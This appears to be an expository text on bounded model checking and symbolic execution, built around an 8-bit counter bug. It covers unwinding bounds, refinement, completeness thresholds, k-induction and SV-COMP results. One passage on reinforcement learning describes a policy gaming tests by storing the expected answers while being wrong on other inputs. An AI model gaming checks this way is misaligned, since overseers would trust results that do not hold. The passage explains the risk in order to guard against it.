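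It is also easy to set the limit off by one. A loop that runs its body B times tests its condition B + 1 times, since the last test ends the loop. *What is loop unwinding* states that CBMC's limit counts the tests. The two-copy version of `count8` therefore corresponds to `--unwind 3`, and a check on 256 bytes needs `--unwind 257`. With `--unwind 256`, unwinding assertions would expose the mistake. If CBMC instead cut the loop silently, every run on an array of exactly 256 bytes would end before the comparison that reveals the fault, so the check would pass.

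ESBMC counts the same way as CBMC in an example from ESBMC's *Usage*, where a loop reduces an unknown number to zero. With a limit of 3, the printed run starts at 3,170,305 and goes down twice before the unwinding assertion fails. Kani's tutorial also tells users to set the limit one higher than the number of iterations, and warns that loops with `break` or `continue` may need two or three more. But goto-instrument, a companion program to CBMC that accepts the same option, counts how many times the loop body runs. The CBMC page attributes this difference to historical reasons and notes that a limit one too high is safe, though it may take more time.

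### Alive2 and the refinement of compiled code

Compilers rewrite programs to make them faster, and a faulty rewrite changes what the program does. LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang and the standard Rust compiler, translates source code into an intermediate language, LLVM IR, and optimizes it there. Alive2 checks whether a rewritten piece of LLVM IR is a valid replacement for the original. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Alive2 as a bounded tool that works automatically by sending queries to the SMT solver Z3.

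One rewrite in their paper replaces ((x ⊕ 173) & 94) ⊕ 57 with (x & 94) ⊕ 53, where ⊕ is bitwise "exclusive or" and & is bitwise "and". The query is whether the two expressions differ for some x. They never do, because the constants combine: 173 & 94 is 12, and 12 ⊕ 57 is 53. The new version saves one operation.

Plain equality is too strict a test for many correct rewrites, because some operations have undefined behaviour. In C, adding 1 to the largest signed integer is undefined, so the language places no requirement on what the program does next. A compiler may therefore replace the signed comparison `x + 1 > x` with the constant 1. The two agree wherever the addition is defined, and when `x` is 2,147,483,647 any result is acceptable because the original code's behaviour is undefined.

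Alive2 therefore checks refinement. For every input on which the old code is defined, the new code must also be defined and must give the same result. To find a violation, the solver looks for an input x such that

```
old is defined on x ∧ (new is undefined on x ∨ old(x) ≠ new(x))
```

The reverse change, replacing the constant 1 with `x + 1 > x`, is an error. The solver would return x = 2,147,483,647, for which the old code is defined and the new code is not. Real queries are more complicated, partly because LLVM also has "poison" values, which mark the result of a faulty operation and cause undefined behaviour only if the program later uses them in certain ways.

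Alive2 gives one of four answers. It can report that the change is correct, with the cautious message "Transformation seems to be correct!", or that it is incorrect, with an input that shows the difference. It can also fail to prove the change correct or incorrect, for instance because Z3 ran out of time, or stop with an error because the code contains something it doesn't support.

The caution is justified for code with loops. Alive2 unrolls loops only up to a bound and leaves longer runs out of the query, which is a silent cut. If a compiler wrongly narrowed the counter in `count_ref` to 8 bits, producing `count8`, Alive2 would accept the change unless it unrolled the loop far enough to count 256 zeros. The bound doesn't affect checks of short, loop-free code, like the rewrite with three constants.

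### One large formula or many small ones

CBMC's documentation describes the translation of a program into equations as symbolic execution, and the two methods share most of their techniques. They differ in how they handle branches that meet again. For an array of two bytes, symbolic execution kept four separate states, while the formula above has a single variable c₂ for the count on all the paths. With 256 bytes, there are 2^256 paths but only 256 conditional equations for each function. Delmas and colleagues note that the number of equations is generally proportional to the bound times the size of the loop body. It grows faster with nested loops, because every copy of the outer body contains all the copies of the inner one.

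The formula still contains the choices between paths, and the solver has to handle them. It can often rule out many at once, but this is not guaranteed. Delmas and colleagues give an example from Firecracker, the program that runs the virtual machines behind Amazon's Lambda service. Firecracker's code includes Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, a loop of three assignments. For 64-bit inputs the loop runs at most 93 times, so a limit of 94 covers every run. Kani had not produced a result after an hour. The formula contained dozens of copies of a 64-bit remainder operation, and each copy turns into a large amount of Boolean logic.

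A solver that runs out of time on a single large formula gives no partial results, whereas an hour of symbolic execution would at least have produced results for some of the paths. Raising the bound in steps helps, since each completed bound has its own verdict. Symbolic execution's per-path formulas are also simpler, because many variables have known values on a single path. For example, the counter in `count8` has a known value on each path, but in the large formula it is an unknown that depends on all the bytes read so far.

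CBMC can work either way. Its option `--paths` makes it explore one path at a time.

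## What a pass within the bound proves, and when it extends further

For a program C, input assumptions A, a property P, a bound k and a model M of the machine, a pass establishes:

```
for every input x that satisfies A,
    for every run of C on x in M that goes round each loop at most k times,
        the run satisfies P
```

A pass means that no input causes a failure within the bound. If a run continues past the bound, the check covers at most the part within it. The claim depends on A, P, k and M, and leaving any of them out may make it false.

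Without the property, "the program passed" could mean almost anything. For `count8` it could mean only that the program stays inside the array.

The assumptions matter because a pass covers only calls that satisfy them. *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of `read_u32`, a function from an operating system that a language model helped to write. It reads four consecutive bytes from a pointer without checking that four bytes are there. If the only assumption is that the pointer is not null, the checker finds a counterexample with a shorter buffer. The function passes if four bytes are assumed to be readable, but other code can still call it with a three-byte buffer, and the pass does not cover that call.

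The machine model includes the sizes of the number types. In C, a `long` has 32 bits under some data models and 64 under others. A program that converts an `int` to a `long` before squaring it can be free of overflow with a 64-bit `long` but overflow with a 32-bit one, starting at an input of 46,341. A pass under one model therefore doesn't prove that the program is free of overflow on a machine that uses the other.

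### Raising the bound on the counting example

Suppose the checker compares `count8` with `count_ref` on all arrays of up to 8 bytes, and `count8` passes. There are 2^64 arrays of length 8 alone, and testing them one by one at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

It still passes at every bound up to 255 and fails at 256, where the array of 256 zeros is the only counterexample. At length 257 there are 65,536 counterexamples: the array of 257 zeros, and the arrays with 256 zeros and one nonzero byte, which can be in any of 257 positions and have any of 255 values.

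The passes at smaller bounds do exclude some faults. A pass at 8 rules out a three-bit counter, which would return 0 for eight zeros, and a pass at 255 rules out a seven-bit counter. But a pass at 255, like a pass at 8, does not show that little can go wrong with longer arrays. A bound of 256 is not enough for every program either. If a model writes the function with a 16-bit counter, the check passes until the arrays reach 65,536 bytes.

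No bound is large enough for every program. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves this for a simple check that monitors a program for a fixed number of steps. The proof uses a program that counts down from d and then performs a forbidden operation at step 2d + 3. A 100-step check misses the operation if d is 49, and a longer check misses it if d is large enough. Testing a fixed, finite set of inputs isn't enough either, because a program can be safe on every input except one outside the set.

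### Passing tests, and programs chosen for passing them

Tests, by contrast, support a statistical claim about how often a program fails. Suppose N tests, drawn independently from some distribution of inputs, all pass. If the program failed on a share p of inputs from that distribution, the chance of all N tests passing would be (1 − p)^N, which is about e^(−pN) for small p. For p = 3/N that is e^(−3), or about 5 percent. A tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate for that distribution is below about 3/N. After 300 passes the limit is 1 percent, and after a million it is three in a million.

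This claim has no limit on length, because the distribution can include arrays of any size. However, it allows some failures, and it holds only if each input is as frequent in use as in the tests. It is true of `count8` on uniformly random arrays of length 256, but a user who passes in a freshly cleared 4,096-byte buffer still gets the wrong answer, 0.

The bounded check is better than random testing at finding rare failures on small inputs. If one array in a hundred makes a program fail, a few hundred random tests will probably find a failure, whatever the arrays' length. Andrews, Zhang and Groce (2010) compared random unit testing with exhaustive testing up to a bound, by analysis and by experiment, and found exhaustive testing better only when a small proportion of the possible tests failed.

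The figure 3/N also assumes that the program was fixed before the tests were drawn and was not selected for passing them. Suppose a model writes 10,000 programs, each with a failure rate of 2 percent, and a developer runs 300 tests on each and keeps those that pass them all. Each program passes with probability 0.98^300, or about 0.23 percent, so about 23 survive. Passing 300 tests would normally put a program's failure rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, but every survivor still has a failure rate of 2 percent.

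The 3/N limit can be corrected if the whole list of programs was fixed before the tests were drawn. The chance that at least one of M programs with failure rate p passes all N tests is at most M(1 − p)^N. To keep this below 5 percent, the tester replaces the 3 in 3/N with the natural logarithm of 20M. For 10,000 programs this is about 12.2, so the limit after 300 tests rises from 1 percent to about 4 percent, and this higher limit holds for the programs that passed.

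In reinforcement learning, the list of programs is not fixed in advance, because the policy changes in response to the test results. The correction would therefore have to count every program the policy could have written. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^1000 texts of 200 tokens, and the logarithm in the formula is about 2,306. With fewer tests than that, the formula gives no limit on the failure rate. In an extreme case, the policy learns to write a program that stores the expected answers to the tests and is wrong on every other input. A tester can recover the 3/N claim for one finished program by drawing N new tests after training has ended.

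A bounded pass avoids this problem because it covers every array within the bound rather than a sample. If the checker made no mistake, the result is as true of the ten-thousandth program a policy writes as of the first. To pass by storing answers, a program would have to store the right one for every array within the bound, which would make it correct on all of them.

The mix of programs being checked affects what a pass suggests about inputs beyond the bound. Suppose one policy writes 1,000 programs, of which 500 are correct, 490 fail on some short array, and 10 fail only on long ones. A check on short arrays accepts 510 programs, and about 2 percent of those are wrong. If another policy writes 100 correct programs, 800 that fail on some short array, and 100 that fail only on long ones, the same check accepts 200, and half of those are wrong. The guarantee for short arrays is the same in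 both cases. A user who trusts an accepted program on long arrays is relying on how rarely the policy writes programs that fail only there, which the check does not measure.

### When a bound is large enough

A bounded pass is a complete proof if the unwinding assertion also passes, because then no run that meets the assumptions goes past the bound. The result no longer needs the qualifier "at most k times". For example, suppose `count8` only receives messages from a protocol that limits them to 255 bytes. If the specification includes this limit, a passing check with a bound of 255 covers every permitted run and proves `count8` correct.

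Without such a limit, someone has to show that longer runs can't introduce a new violation. In *Completeness and Complexity of Bounded Model Checking*, Clarke, Kroening and colleagues define a completeness threshold as a length such that, if there are no counterexamples up to it, there are none at all. Every finite system has one. The smallest threshold is 0 if the property is true, and otherwise it is the length of the shortest counterexample. For `count8` compared with `count_ref`, the smallest threshold is 256. But knowing the smallest threshold would almost settle whether the property holds, and they point out that finding it is at least as hard as checking the property.

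They therefore look for a larger threshold that depends only on the system's states and the steps between them. The system can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each state and an arrow for each possible step. Every reachable state has a shortest path from a starting state. The length of the longest of these paths is the system's diameter measured from the start, and a check to that depth finds any reachable bad state.

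The diameter is hard to compute, so tools can instead use the recurrence diameter, which is the length of the longest path that never visits a state twice. A shortest path never repeats a state, because removing the loop would shorten it, so the recurrence diameter is at least as large as the diameter. It can be much larger. In a system of five states where each can step directly to every other, the diameter is 1 but the recurrence diameter is 4, because a path can visit all five states without repeating one.

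In the counting example, whose state consists of the two counters c and r, the diameter and the recurrence diameter are both 4,294,967,295. They are this large because r has 2^32 possible values and reaching r = 1,000,000, for example, requires reading a million zeros. The first error, however, is at step 256. If both counters have 32 bits, both diameters stay the same, but there is no error to find.

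Clarke and colleagues say counters are the main cause of such long paths in hardware. Circuits without counters can be much easier to check. They cite an earlier study in which about a quarter of the components had a diameter below 20. In the worst case, the threshold grows exponentially with the number of state bits, and solving the formula can take time exponential in its size, which makes the procedure doubly exponential. Developers normally use bounded model checking to find bugs, not to prove that there are none.

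For programs whose input can be arbitrarily large, the number of states is infinite and the diameter usually is too. Reinhard, Fasse and Jacobs (2023), in *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety of Array Traversing Programs*, look for a threshold on the input's size instead of the number of steps. They consider loops of this form, where s is the array's size and L, R and Z are constants:

```
for i from L to s − R:
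    read a[i + Z]
```

With L = 0, R = 2 and Z = 2, the loop does not run for arrays of size 0 or 1, so a check limited to those sizes passes. At size 2 the loop runs once and reads `a[2]`, which is outside the array.

In general, the loop runs at least once if s is at least L + R. The first read is at index L + Z, which is too low if L + Z < 0. The last read is at index s − R + Z, which is too high if s − R + Z ≥ s, that is, if Z − R ≥ 0. Neither error condition depends on s, so either every array long enough for the loop to run triggers an error or none does. Checking a single size of at least L + R is therefore enough for all such arrays.

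The loop in `count8` has this form, with L = 0, R = 1 and Z = 0. Reinhard and colleagues also show that extra work inside the loop does not change the threshold if its memory accesses don't depend on the array's size. A check on arrays of length 1 therefore proves that `count8` never reads outside an array of any length. The threshold depends on the property as well as the program, since `count8` needs a bound of 1 for memory safety and 256 for the right count.

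A threshold is valid only for the machine model used to derive it, and this derivation treats i as an integer of unlimited size. Suppose a model writes the loop in C with an 8-bit signed index and compares it with a signed length. On common machines the index wraps from 127 to −128, and the program reads memory before the start of the array. This happens only if the array has at least 128 elements, so a check at length 1 would miss it.

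Reinhard and colleagues derived their thresholds by hand, for programs that go through arrays without allocating or freeing memory. They plan to automate the method and add it to CBMC. Until a tool can do this, users choose a bound based on the intuition that errors appear early. *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety* (2023), a short paper on the same idea, warns that bounded proofs "can easily convey a false sense of correctness" because nothing formal supports that intuition.

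### Induction over the loop

A bounded model checker can carry out both parts of the usual proof for `count_ref`, the start and the single pass through the loop, because each of them concerns only a fixed number of steps. For the second part, the tool starts from any state that satisfies the property, whether or not the program can reach it. In the counting example, the property is that both counters agree, and the check is a program without a loop:

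```c
unsigned char c = any_value();
unsigned      r = any_value();
assume(c == r);                   /* the counters agree before the step */

unsigned char x = any_value();    /* the next byte of the array */
if (x == 0) { c++; r++; }

assert(c == r);                   /* do they still agree after it? */
```

The solver finds exactly one pair of counter values that violates the assertion. When c and r are both 255 and the next byte is zero, c becomes 0 and r becomes 256. If c has 32 bits like r, the solver finds no violation, because adding 1 to two equal numbers of the same width gives equal numbers, even when both wrap around to 0. Since both counters also start at 0, this proves that the 32-bit version is correct for arrays of every length. The solver had to check one pass through the loop, rather than the four billion steps that the diameter would require.

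The original check ran `count8` to the end and then ran `count_ref`, whereas the program above advances both one byte at a time. Merging the loops is safe because both functions read the same array and neither changes it. But a person or a tool has to establish this, and there may be no simple way to match up the steps of two functions that process their data in different orders.

Some true properties fail this check because the tool also considers states that the program can never reach. Suppose three variables start with the values 1, 2 and 3, and each step moves the values one place to the left and the first value to the end. The first two variables always differ. But the state (1, 2, 2) also satisfies this property, and the next state, (2, 2, 1), violates it. The program never reaches (1, 2, 2), but the check fails because nothing in it excludes that state.

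k-induction strengthens the starting point by assuming that the property held in k states in a row. The formula for the induction step is the one from bounded model checking without the condition that the run begins in a starting state:

```
P(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ P(s₁) ∧ … ∧ P(sₖ₋₁) ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬P(sₖ)
```

With k = 2, the induction step still fails for the rotating variables, because (1, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 1) satisfy the property but the next state, (1, 1, 2), does not. With k = 3, the formula has no solution. If three states in a row satisfy the property, all three pairs of values differ, so the next state must satisfy it too.

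*Counterexample-Guided k-Induction Verification for Fast Bug Detection* (2017) describes a tool that runs three checks for each k. The base case is an ordinary bounded check from the starting states, and a violation there is a real bug. The forward condition tests whether all runs have ended within the bound, as an unwinding assertion does. The third is the induction step. If the base case finds no violation and one of the other two checks succeeds, the property holds on all runs. If neither succeeds, the tool raises k and tries again.

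On `count8`, the base case finds no counterexample until k reaches 256, and the induction step fails every time. A larger k doesn't help the induction step, because the counters can stay at 255 while the program reads any number of nonzero bytes, then differ after the next zero. If the tool runs out of time at k = 50, it reports "unknown", whereas a check with a silent cut would have reported a pass.

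Other properties are true but cannot be proved with any value of k. *Software Verification with PDR* (2019) reports that this happens often in software. For example, a caller that uses the result of `count_ref` as an index might need the counter never to exceed the array's length n. The solver can start from a state in which the counter already equals n although the loop is still at the first byte. The program may then read as many non-zero bytes as k requires and then a zero, which raises the counter above n.

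A stronger statement removes such states. The counter never exceeds i, the number of bytes read so far, and i never exceeds n. Each pass through the loop preserves both facts, and together they imply the property. Dantas and colleagues explain that adding such auxiliary invariants is the standard remedy. They also describe methods in which a neural network proposes candidate invariants and a formal check tests whether each one is valid, so a bad candidate wastes time but cannot produce a false proof.

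Adding k-induction to an existing checker can take little work. *Benchmarking Software Model Checkers on Automotive Code* (2020) describes a version of CBMC that does this by rewriting the input program, much as in the example above, and running CBMC on both the original and the rewritten program. This version is meant for embedded C programs with a single unbounded main loop and is not a general extension of CBMC.

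### The small-scope hypothesis

Without a threshold or an induction proof, people who trust a bounded pass usually rely on the small-scope hypothesis, the conjecture that most bugs show up on some small input. It goes back to 1996 work by Daniel Jackson and Craig Damon and underlies Alloy, Jackson's language for modelling software designs. Alloy's analysis tool searches for counterexamples among all structures up to a size limit, such as five objects of each type.

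In *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures*, Marinov, Andoni and colleagues tested the hypothesis on ten Java data structures, including search trees, heaps and hash tables. They made between 205 and 297 faulty copies of each structure, called mutants, by changing one operator, variable or method call in each copy. Then they generated every valid input up to a given size and counted how many mutants gave a different result from the original on at least one input.

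For the search tree, testing on all trees of up to six nodes exposed 270 of 272 mutants, and the other two behaved exactly like the original. Inputs with at most seven objects exposed more than 90 percent of mutants for eight of the ten structures, and just under 90 percent for the remaining two. Marinov and colleagues inspected some of the surviving mutants for those two structures. For one structure, all the inspected mutants were equivalent to the original program. For the other, they could not show this for every mutant they inspected.

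They also compared the exhaustive tests with the same number of random tests drawn from slightly larger inputs. The exhaustive tests exposed more mutants in five structures, the random tests exposed more in two, and three were tied. The differences were mostly small, so at these sizes the results support using small inputs more strongly than they support testing all of them.

Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues repeated the experiment in *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs* (2012), using 20 benchmark problems in a logic programming language. They measured input size by the number of different constants. Small inputs again caught nearly all the mutants that really differed from the original, but the rate could jump suddenly. For a labyrinth puzzle, inputs with up to seven constants caught 7 percent of the mutants, with no sign that allowing an eighth would raise the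 rate to 94 percent.

Oetsch and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether a given size is sufficient, even for a very restricted class of logic programs. But Momtahan's *Towards A Small Model Theorem for Alloy* outlines a theorem that gives a sufficient size for some Alloy formulas, so checking them no longer relies on the small-scope hypothesis.

This evidence may not carry over to programs that a checker has selected. One reason is that the mutants imitate simple slips by human programmers, such as a wrong variable or `<` in place of `<=`. Marinov and colleagues made no changes that narrow a variable's type, and a narrower type is the only difference between `count_ref` and `count8`. Their experiment could not have produced this fault, so the 99 percent rate doesn't measure how common such faults are in learned code.

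The other reason is that nobody had filtered the mutants with a checker before the experiment, so they still included faults that were easy to find. After a check up to six nodes, every remaining faulty program needs a larger input to fail. The hypothesis may therefore be true of all the programs a model writes and still be false of every wrong program the checker accepts. In training, the accepted programs also influence what the policy writes next. Selection can favor faults that appear only on larger inputs only if the policy writes them, so the risk depends on how often a particular policy does, which neither experiment measured.

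## Path explosion and what each remedy gives up

Raising the bound exposes faults that smaller inputs cannot trigger. But in symbolic execution, the number of paths can grow exponentially with the bound, a problem known as path explosion. Some remedies keep the guarantee and move the work elsewhere, while others cover more code by giving up part of what a pass would have proved.

### How the number of paths grows

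Each byte that `count8` reads sends execution one of two ways, so an array of length m has 2^m paths. If the specification says only that the length is at most k, the paths for all the lengths add up:

```
1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^k  =  2^(k+1) − 1
```

That makes 511 paths for k = 8 and about 8.6 billion for k = 32. At a thousand paths a second, a tool would take half a second to check k = 8 and 99 days to check k = 32. Most of this effort is redundant. The returned count depends only on the number of zeros in the array, which can take only 33 values for an array of 32 bytes. The tool follows 2^32 paths for that length because it also distinguishes where the zeros are.

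If the specification sets no limit on the length, the loop test `i < n` becomes a fork too. After each pass, one state leaves the loop and another continues. The number of paths is still finite, because `n` has 32 bits, but it has about 1.3 billion digits. A server that handles messages until the client disconnects has no such limit, so its tree of paths is infinite. As Li and colleagues point out, KLEE treats every number of iterations as a separate path, so it needs an iteration limit to terminate.

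*Symbolon* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how these obstacles accumulate in libtiff, a library for reading image files. The code first compares two bytes of the file with the valid markers, and execution already forks inside `strcmp`, the C routine that compares strings byte by byte. The code then enters a loop whose limit is a 16-bit number from the file, so execution can fork tens of thousands of times. In any state that gets through the loop, the code multiplies several unknown numbers to compute a buffer size, which makes the solver's later queries much harder.

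Bounded model checking doesn't list the paths, but its solver must still prove that the two counters agree for every pattern of zeros. If the solver proves that they agree after the first byte, whatever its value, then after the second, and so on, it needs only 32 short steps for 32 bytes. If it tries combinations of zeros instead, the number of cases explodes just as the number of paths does.

### Choosing which paths to follow first

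When a tool cannot explore every path, it can explore the more promising ones first. Zhu and colleagues compared 16 search strategies for KLEE, eleven built in and five from later research. Some always take the newest or oldest state, some choose at random, and others prefer states that recently reached new code. One uses a trained neural network to score the states. On 32 open-source programs, with 12 hours per run, the best strategy covered 7.4 times as many lines as the weakest.

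The search order matters only when time runs out before every path is explored, since every complete exploration ends with the same set of paths. Strategies that look for new code help little with `count8`, because the array [0, 1] already executes every line. Picking a side at random at each fork reaches the path with 256 zeros with probability 2^−256, which is far higher than the 2^−2048 for a random array but still too low to find the path in practice.

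### Merging states

The algorithm in King's paper copies a state at each fork and never joins the copies again. State merging joins them when they arrive at the same statement. After the first byte, the counting example has two states, which a tool can merge into one:

```
α₀ = 0 :   c = 1
α₀ ≠ 0 :   c = 0

merged :   c = (if α₀ = 0 then 1 else 0)
```

The merged path condition is "true", because the byte is either zero or not. After 256 bytes there is still one state, but the counter is a sum of 256 conditional terms. To check the assertion, the solver has to compare two long sums over 256 unknown bytes, which is essentially the formula a bounded model checker would have built. If the program later uses the counter as a loop limit, execution forks again, because the counter's value is no longer known.

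A tool can also merge more selectively, combining two states only if their counters have the same values. In the version of the check that advances both counters one byte at a time, this leaves m + 1 states after m bytes, one for each possible number of zeros. After 256 bytes there are 257 states, and one of them has c = 0 and r = 256. Its path condition requires every byte to be zero, so the solver finds the counterexample at once. By then the tool has forked only 32,896 times.

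| Merging | States after 256 bytes | Counters | Path condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2^256 | plain numbers | one simple condition per byte |
| States with equal counters | 257 | plain numbers | "exactly j of the 256 bytes are zero" |
| All states | 1 | sums of 256 conditional terms | "true" |

Merging preserves the full guarantee, because the merged state describes exactly the inputs of the states that went into it. But the resulting formula may be too hard for the solver, which leaves the verdict unknown, and it is difficult to predict which merges will help. Selective merging works here because the counters are the only values that matter to the property. In a larger program, a tool would have to discover which values matter.

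Veritesting applies the same idea to whole stretches of code. It translates simple branching code directly into a formula, much as a bounded model checker does, and returns to following separate paths when it reaches something it can't translate, such as a system call.

### Summaries of loops and functions

A loop summary replaces all the iterations with one statement of their combined effect. If a loop adds 3 to `x` on each of n passes, the summary is that `x` grows by 3n. The exact summary of the loop in `count8` is that `c` equals the number of zeros among the first n bytes, modulo 256, but the usual solver theories of numbers and arrays have no operation for counting the zeros in an array of unknown length.

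A weaker summary, such as "c is at most n", is also true of the loop. It is enough to show that a caller can use the result as an index into a table of n + 1 elements, but a checker using it to verify the count would raise a false alarm, because it allows values that the loop never produces. Leaving out "modulo 256" is worse, because a tool that derived its summary for integers of unlimited size would pass `count8`. Li and colleagues note that automatic methods for finding loop invariants may work only for simple loops.

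Function summaries let a tool analyse a function once instead of at every call. Suppose a program runs `count8` on three separate arrays of 8 bytes. Each call has 256 paths, so the three together have about 16.8 million. A tool with summaries works out the 256 cases and inserts them as a formula at each call. The resulting formula still contains the combinations, so this too moves work to the solver.

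A contract is a shorter kind of summary that states what a function requires of its inputs and what it guarantees about its result. The tool checks the function against its contract once, then checks the callers using only the contract. A guarantee that is too weak causes false alarms in the callers. If nobody has checked the function against its contract, a false guarantee can make every caller pass wrongly. An agent can also write the contracts, but then someone has to check whether they express what the programmer meant.

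### Fixing values and removing code

Concretisation, which DART uses when its solver can't handle an expression, also reduces the number of paths. Suppose the tool sets 250 bytes of a 256-byte array to zero and leaves six unknown. Only 64 paths remain, and one of them exposes the fault in `count8`. If the tool sets the 250 bytes to 1 instead, all 64 paths pass. Each check covers about 281 trillion arrays, a tiny fraction of the 2^2048 possible. The passing result is valid as a partial certificate only if the certificate lists the fixed bytes among its assumptions.

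Slicing removes statements that cannot affect the property. The tool starts from the variables in the property and works backwards, keeping each statement that changes one of them and each condition that decides whether such a statement runs. It then adds the variables that those statements read and repeats the process until it finds nothing new.

How many paths slicing removes depends on the property. Whether `count8` reads outside the array does not depend on the counter, so slicing can remove the increment and the branch around it while keeping the read. For arrays of up to 32 bytes, this leaves 33 of 8.6 billion paths. But checking that the count is right requires the counter, which depends on every byte, so slicing removes nothing from the loop.

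Correct slicing preserves the verdict only for the chosen property. It relies on finding every dependency, which is difficult when a program changes variables through pointers. Removing a loop that never ends can also cause a false alarm, because code after the loop then seems reachable.

### Language models inside symbolic execution

*Symbolic Execution in Practice* describes how a language model could reduce path explosion by selecting which path to explore next or by pruning states. A bad selection wastes time, but pruning is a greater risk to the guarantee because if the model prunes a state that contains the error, the exploration can end without finding it and still look complete.

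Symbolon, a system by Zhu and colleagues, goes further and rewrites the program before KLEE runs on it. In libtiff, its agent caps the loop at 23 entries, the most that fit into the 300-byte test file. It also replaces the computed buffer size with a constant, deletes a diagnostic message, and keeps only one of the two valid byte orders. KLEE generates tests from the rewritten program, and Symbolon replays them on the original. Symbolon selects a rewritten version only if that version's tests cover more of the original code. The agent draws on 211 rewriting skills that Symbolon learned from 2,416 small programs.

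On average across the 32 programs, this raised line coverage by a factor of 3.69 and cut peak memory by a factor of 29. It also narrowed the gap between the best and worst search strategies from 7.4 to 1.7. Two of the programs did not improve. In the Linux kernel, Symbolon helped an existing tool find 21 previously unknown bugs.

The rewrites may change what the program does, so even a complete exploration of the rewritten version proves nothing about the original. Full line coverage doesn't make up for this, because a rewrite that capped the counting example at 23 bytes would remove the only faulty path, and its tests would still execute every line.

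In other systems, the model supplies what lies outside the program. Granberry, Ahrendt and colleagues (2026), in *Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution*, used CrossHair on 11 Python web applications. CrossHair normally can't run these applications because they depend on databases. Their agent writes a stand-in for the database that returns symbolic rows, limited by constraints the agent finds in the application's code. It also writes a contract for each function. Of 5,406 functions, CrossHair could execute 4.5 percent without this help and 81 percent with it.

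CrossHair still exhausted the search for only 3.6 percent of the functions, and Granberry and colleagues call even that result "strong evidence, but not a proof". The search has limits, such as following related database objects only three levels deep, and the agent may have inferred a wrong constraint.

CrossHair also reported violations in 39.1 percent of the functions. Most were false alarms, because the stand-in allows database contents that the real database would reject. A second agent sorted the reports, and tests on the unmodified applications then confirmed 221 bugs that CrossHair had found. The first agent had noticed another 829 while writing the contracts. The same model found 1,824 bugs just by reading the code, but it missed 312 of the 1,050 that the combined method found, including a third of CrossHair's. These results make a good case for using symbolic execution alongside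 a model's own reading, but they support the bug reports, which anyone can reproduce, much more than the passes.

*RECON* (Bappah, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) starts from the operation of interest in an Android app and works backwards through its callers, so it never explores code that can't lead there. A language model interprets the branch conditions along the way. The analysis ran 5.8 times faster than angr, but even with the best model, its precision in recovering the conditions was 88.2 percent. Bappah and colleagues say they do not aim for full soundness or completeness.

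AutoExe, a tool by Li and colleagues that uses a language model instead of a solver, avoids endless unrolling by grouping paths that visit the same statements. These groups are finite in number, and AutoExe slices the program for each one. For `count8`, the groups would be the empty array, arrays without zeros, and arrays with at least one zero. The last group contains the array of 256 zeros along with nearly every harmless array, so the grouping doesn't isolate the fault, and the model has to detect the counter's wraparound without its help.

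Li and colleagues tested seven open models. On 85 Python programs with specifications in English, average accuracy was 91.1 percent with AutoExe and 86.4 percent when the model was given the whole program. On 31 programs with handwritten conditions, the averages were 72.4 and 65.9 percent. One of the larger models did worse with AutoExe on both sets. Two small models were also tested on five known bugs in X11, the Unix window system. Each detected three bugs when given the slices, one when given the relevant functions, and none when given the full source files. These figures are probably out of date because today's models are much stronger, but their answers are still estimates.

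An attempt to skip path exploration was less successful. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Symbolic Execution Output Like KLEE?* (2025) describes training GPT-4o to reproduce KLEE's output and identify the path with the most constraints. The model rarely found the right path, succeeding in only four cases.

### How often the verdict is unknown

The results of SV-COMP 2026 give an idea of how far the best current checkers get. Beyer and Strejček list how many tasks each medallist answered correctly or incorrectly, and subtracting these from the total leaves the tasks without a usable verdict. These include timeouts and crashes, but also tasks that a tool skipped. A correct answer counts as a verdict here even if no second program confirmed the evidence that the tool supplied for it. For the winner of each category, the shares are:

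| Category | Tasks | Winner | No usable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 4,145 | Symbiotic | 7% |
| Signed overflow | 8,218 | UParalizer | 18% |
| Reachability of an error | 14,375 | CPAchecker | 41% |
| Larger software systems | 4,394 | Mopsa | 56% |
| All C tasks | 36,402 | UAutomizer | 52% |

The tool with the highest score wins, even if another tool reaches more verdicts. CPAchecker came second overall and reached no verdict on only 38 percent of the C tasks. In the reachability category, ESBMC left 32 percent of tasks without a verdict and Symbiotic left 70 percent.

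The kind of program matters as much as the tool. Symbiotic, which combines slicing with symbolic execution, scored 797 of 929 possible points in SV-COMP on programs derived from software product lines. It scored 284 of 2,046 on programs that react to long sequences of events and have very many branches. It gave only one wrong answer in the reachability category, so the low score comes almost entirely from missing verdicts.

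A correct program can still get an unknown verdict. Symbolic execution can stop at the first counterexample, but it has to finish every path before it can pass a program. On one SV-COMP set of 6,789 programs that all satisfy their property, Symbiotic scored 17 percent of the possible points, while CPAchecker, which combines many methods, scored 64 percent.

Even the way a programmer writes a single line can decide the verdict. In C, a comparison has the value 1 or 0, so the counting loop can do without its branch:

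```c
c += (a[i] == 0);      /* same effect as: if (a[i] == 0) c++; */
```

If both functions in the check use this line, arrays of up to 32 bytes give 33 paths instead of 8.6 billion, although the formula on each path is harder to solve. A correct function may therefore pass when written one way and get an unknown verdict when written the other. So may `count8`, which is correct for arrays this short but wrong for longer ones. Anyone who treats an unknown verdict as a failure will reject long, branching programs more often than short, simple ones, regardless of whether they are correct.

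## Passes that prove little: empty specifications and faulty checkers

A checker can also return a pass that is quick, definite and almost worthless. Suppose someone wants to check `count8` on long arrays but reuses a buffer of 16 bytes:

```c
unsigned n = any_value();
assume(n <= 16);                  /* the buffer holds 16 bytes */
assume(n >= 256);                 /* only long arrays matter here */
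assert(count8(a, n) == count_ref(a, n));
```

If a check assumes that the same number is both at most 16 and at least 256, no run meets the assumptions, so the check passes for any two functions. A pass can also mislead if the specification allows wrong results, the tool's model differs from the real machine, or the checker has a bug. Raising the bound does not fix any of these problems.

### Assumptions that leave out the fault

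Certora's *Vacuity*, a documentation page for a checker of blockchain contracts, gives an even shorter example: a rule that requires x > y and y > x and then asserts "false". By default, the checker marks this rule as verified.

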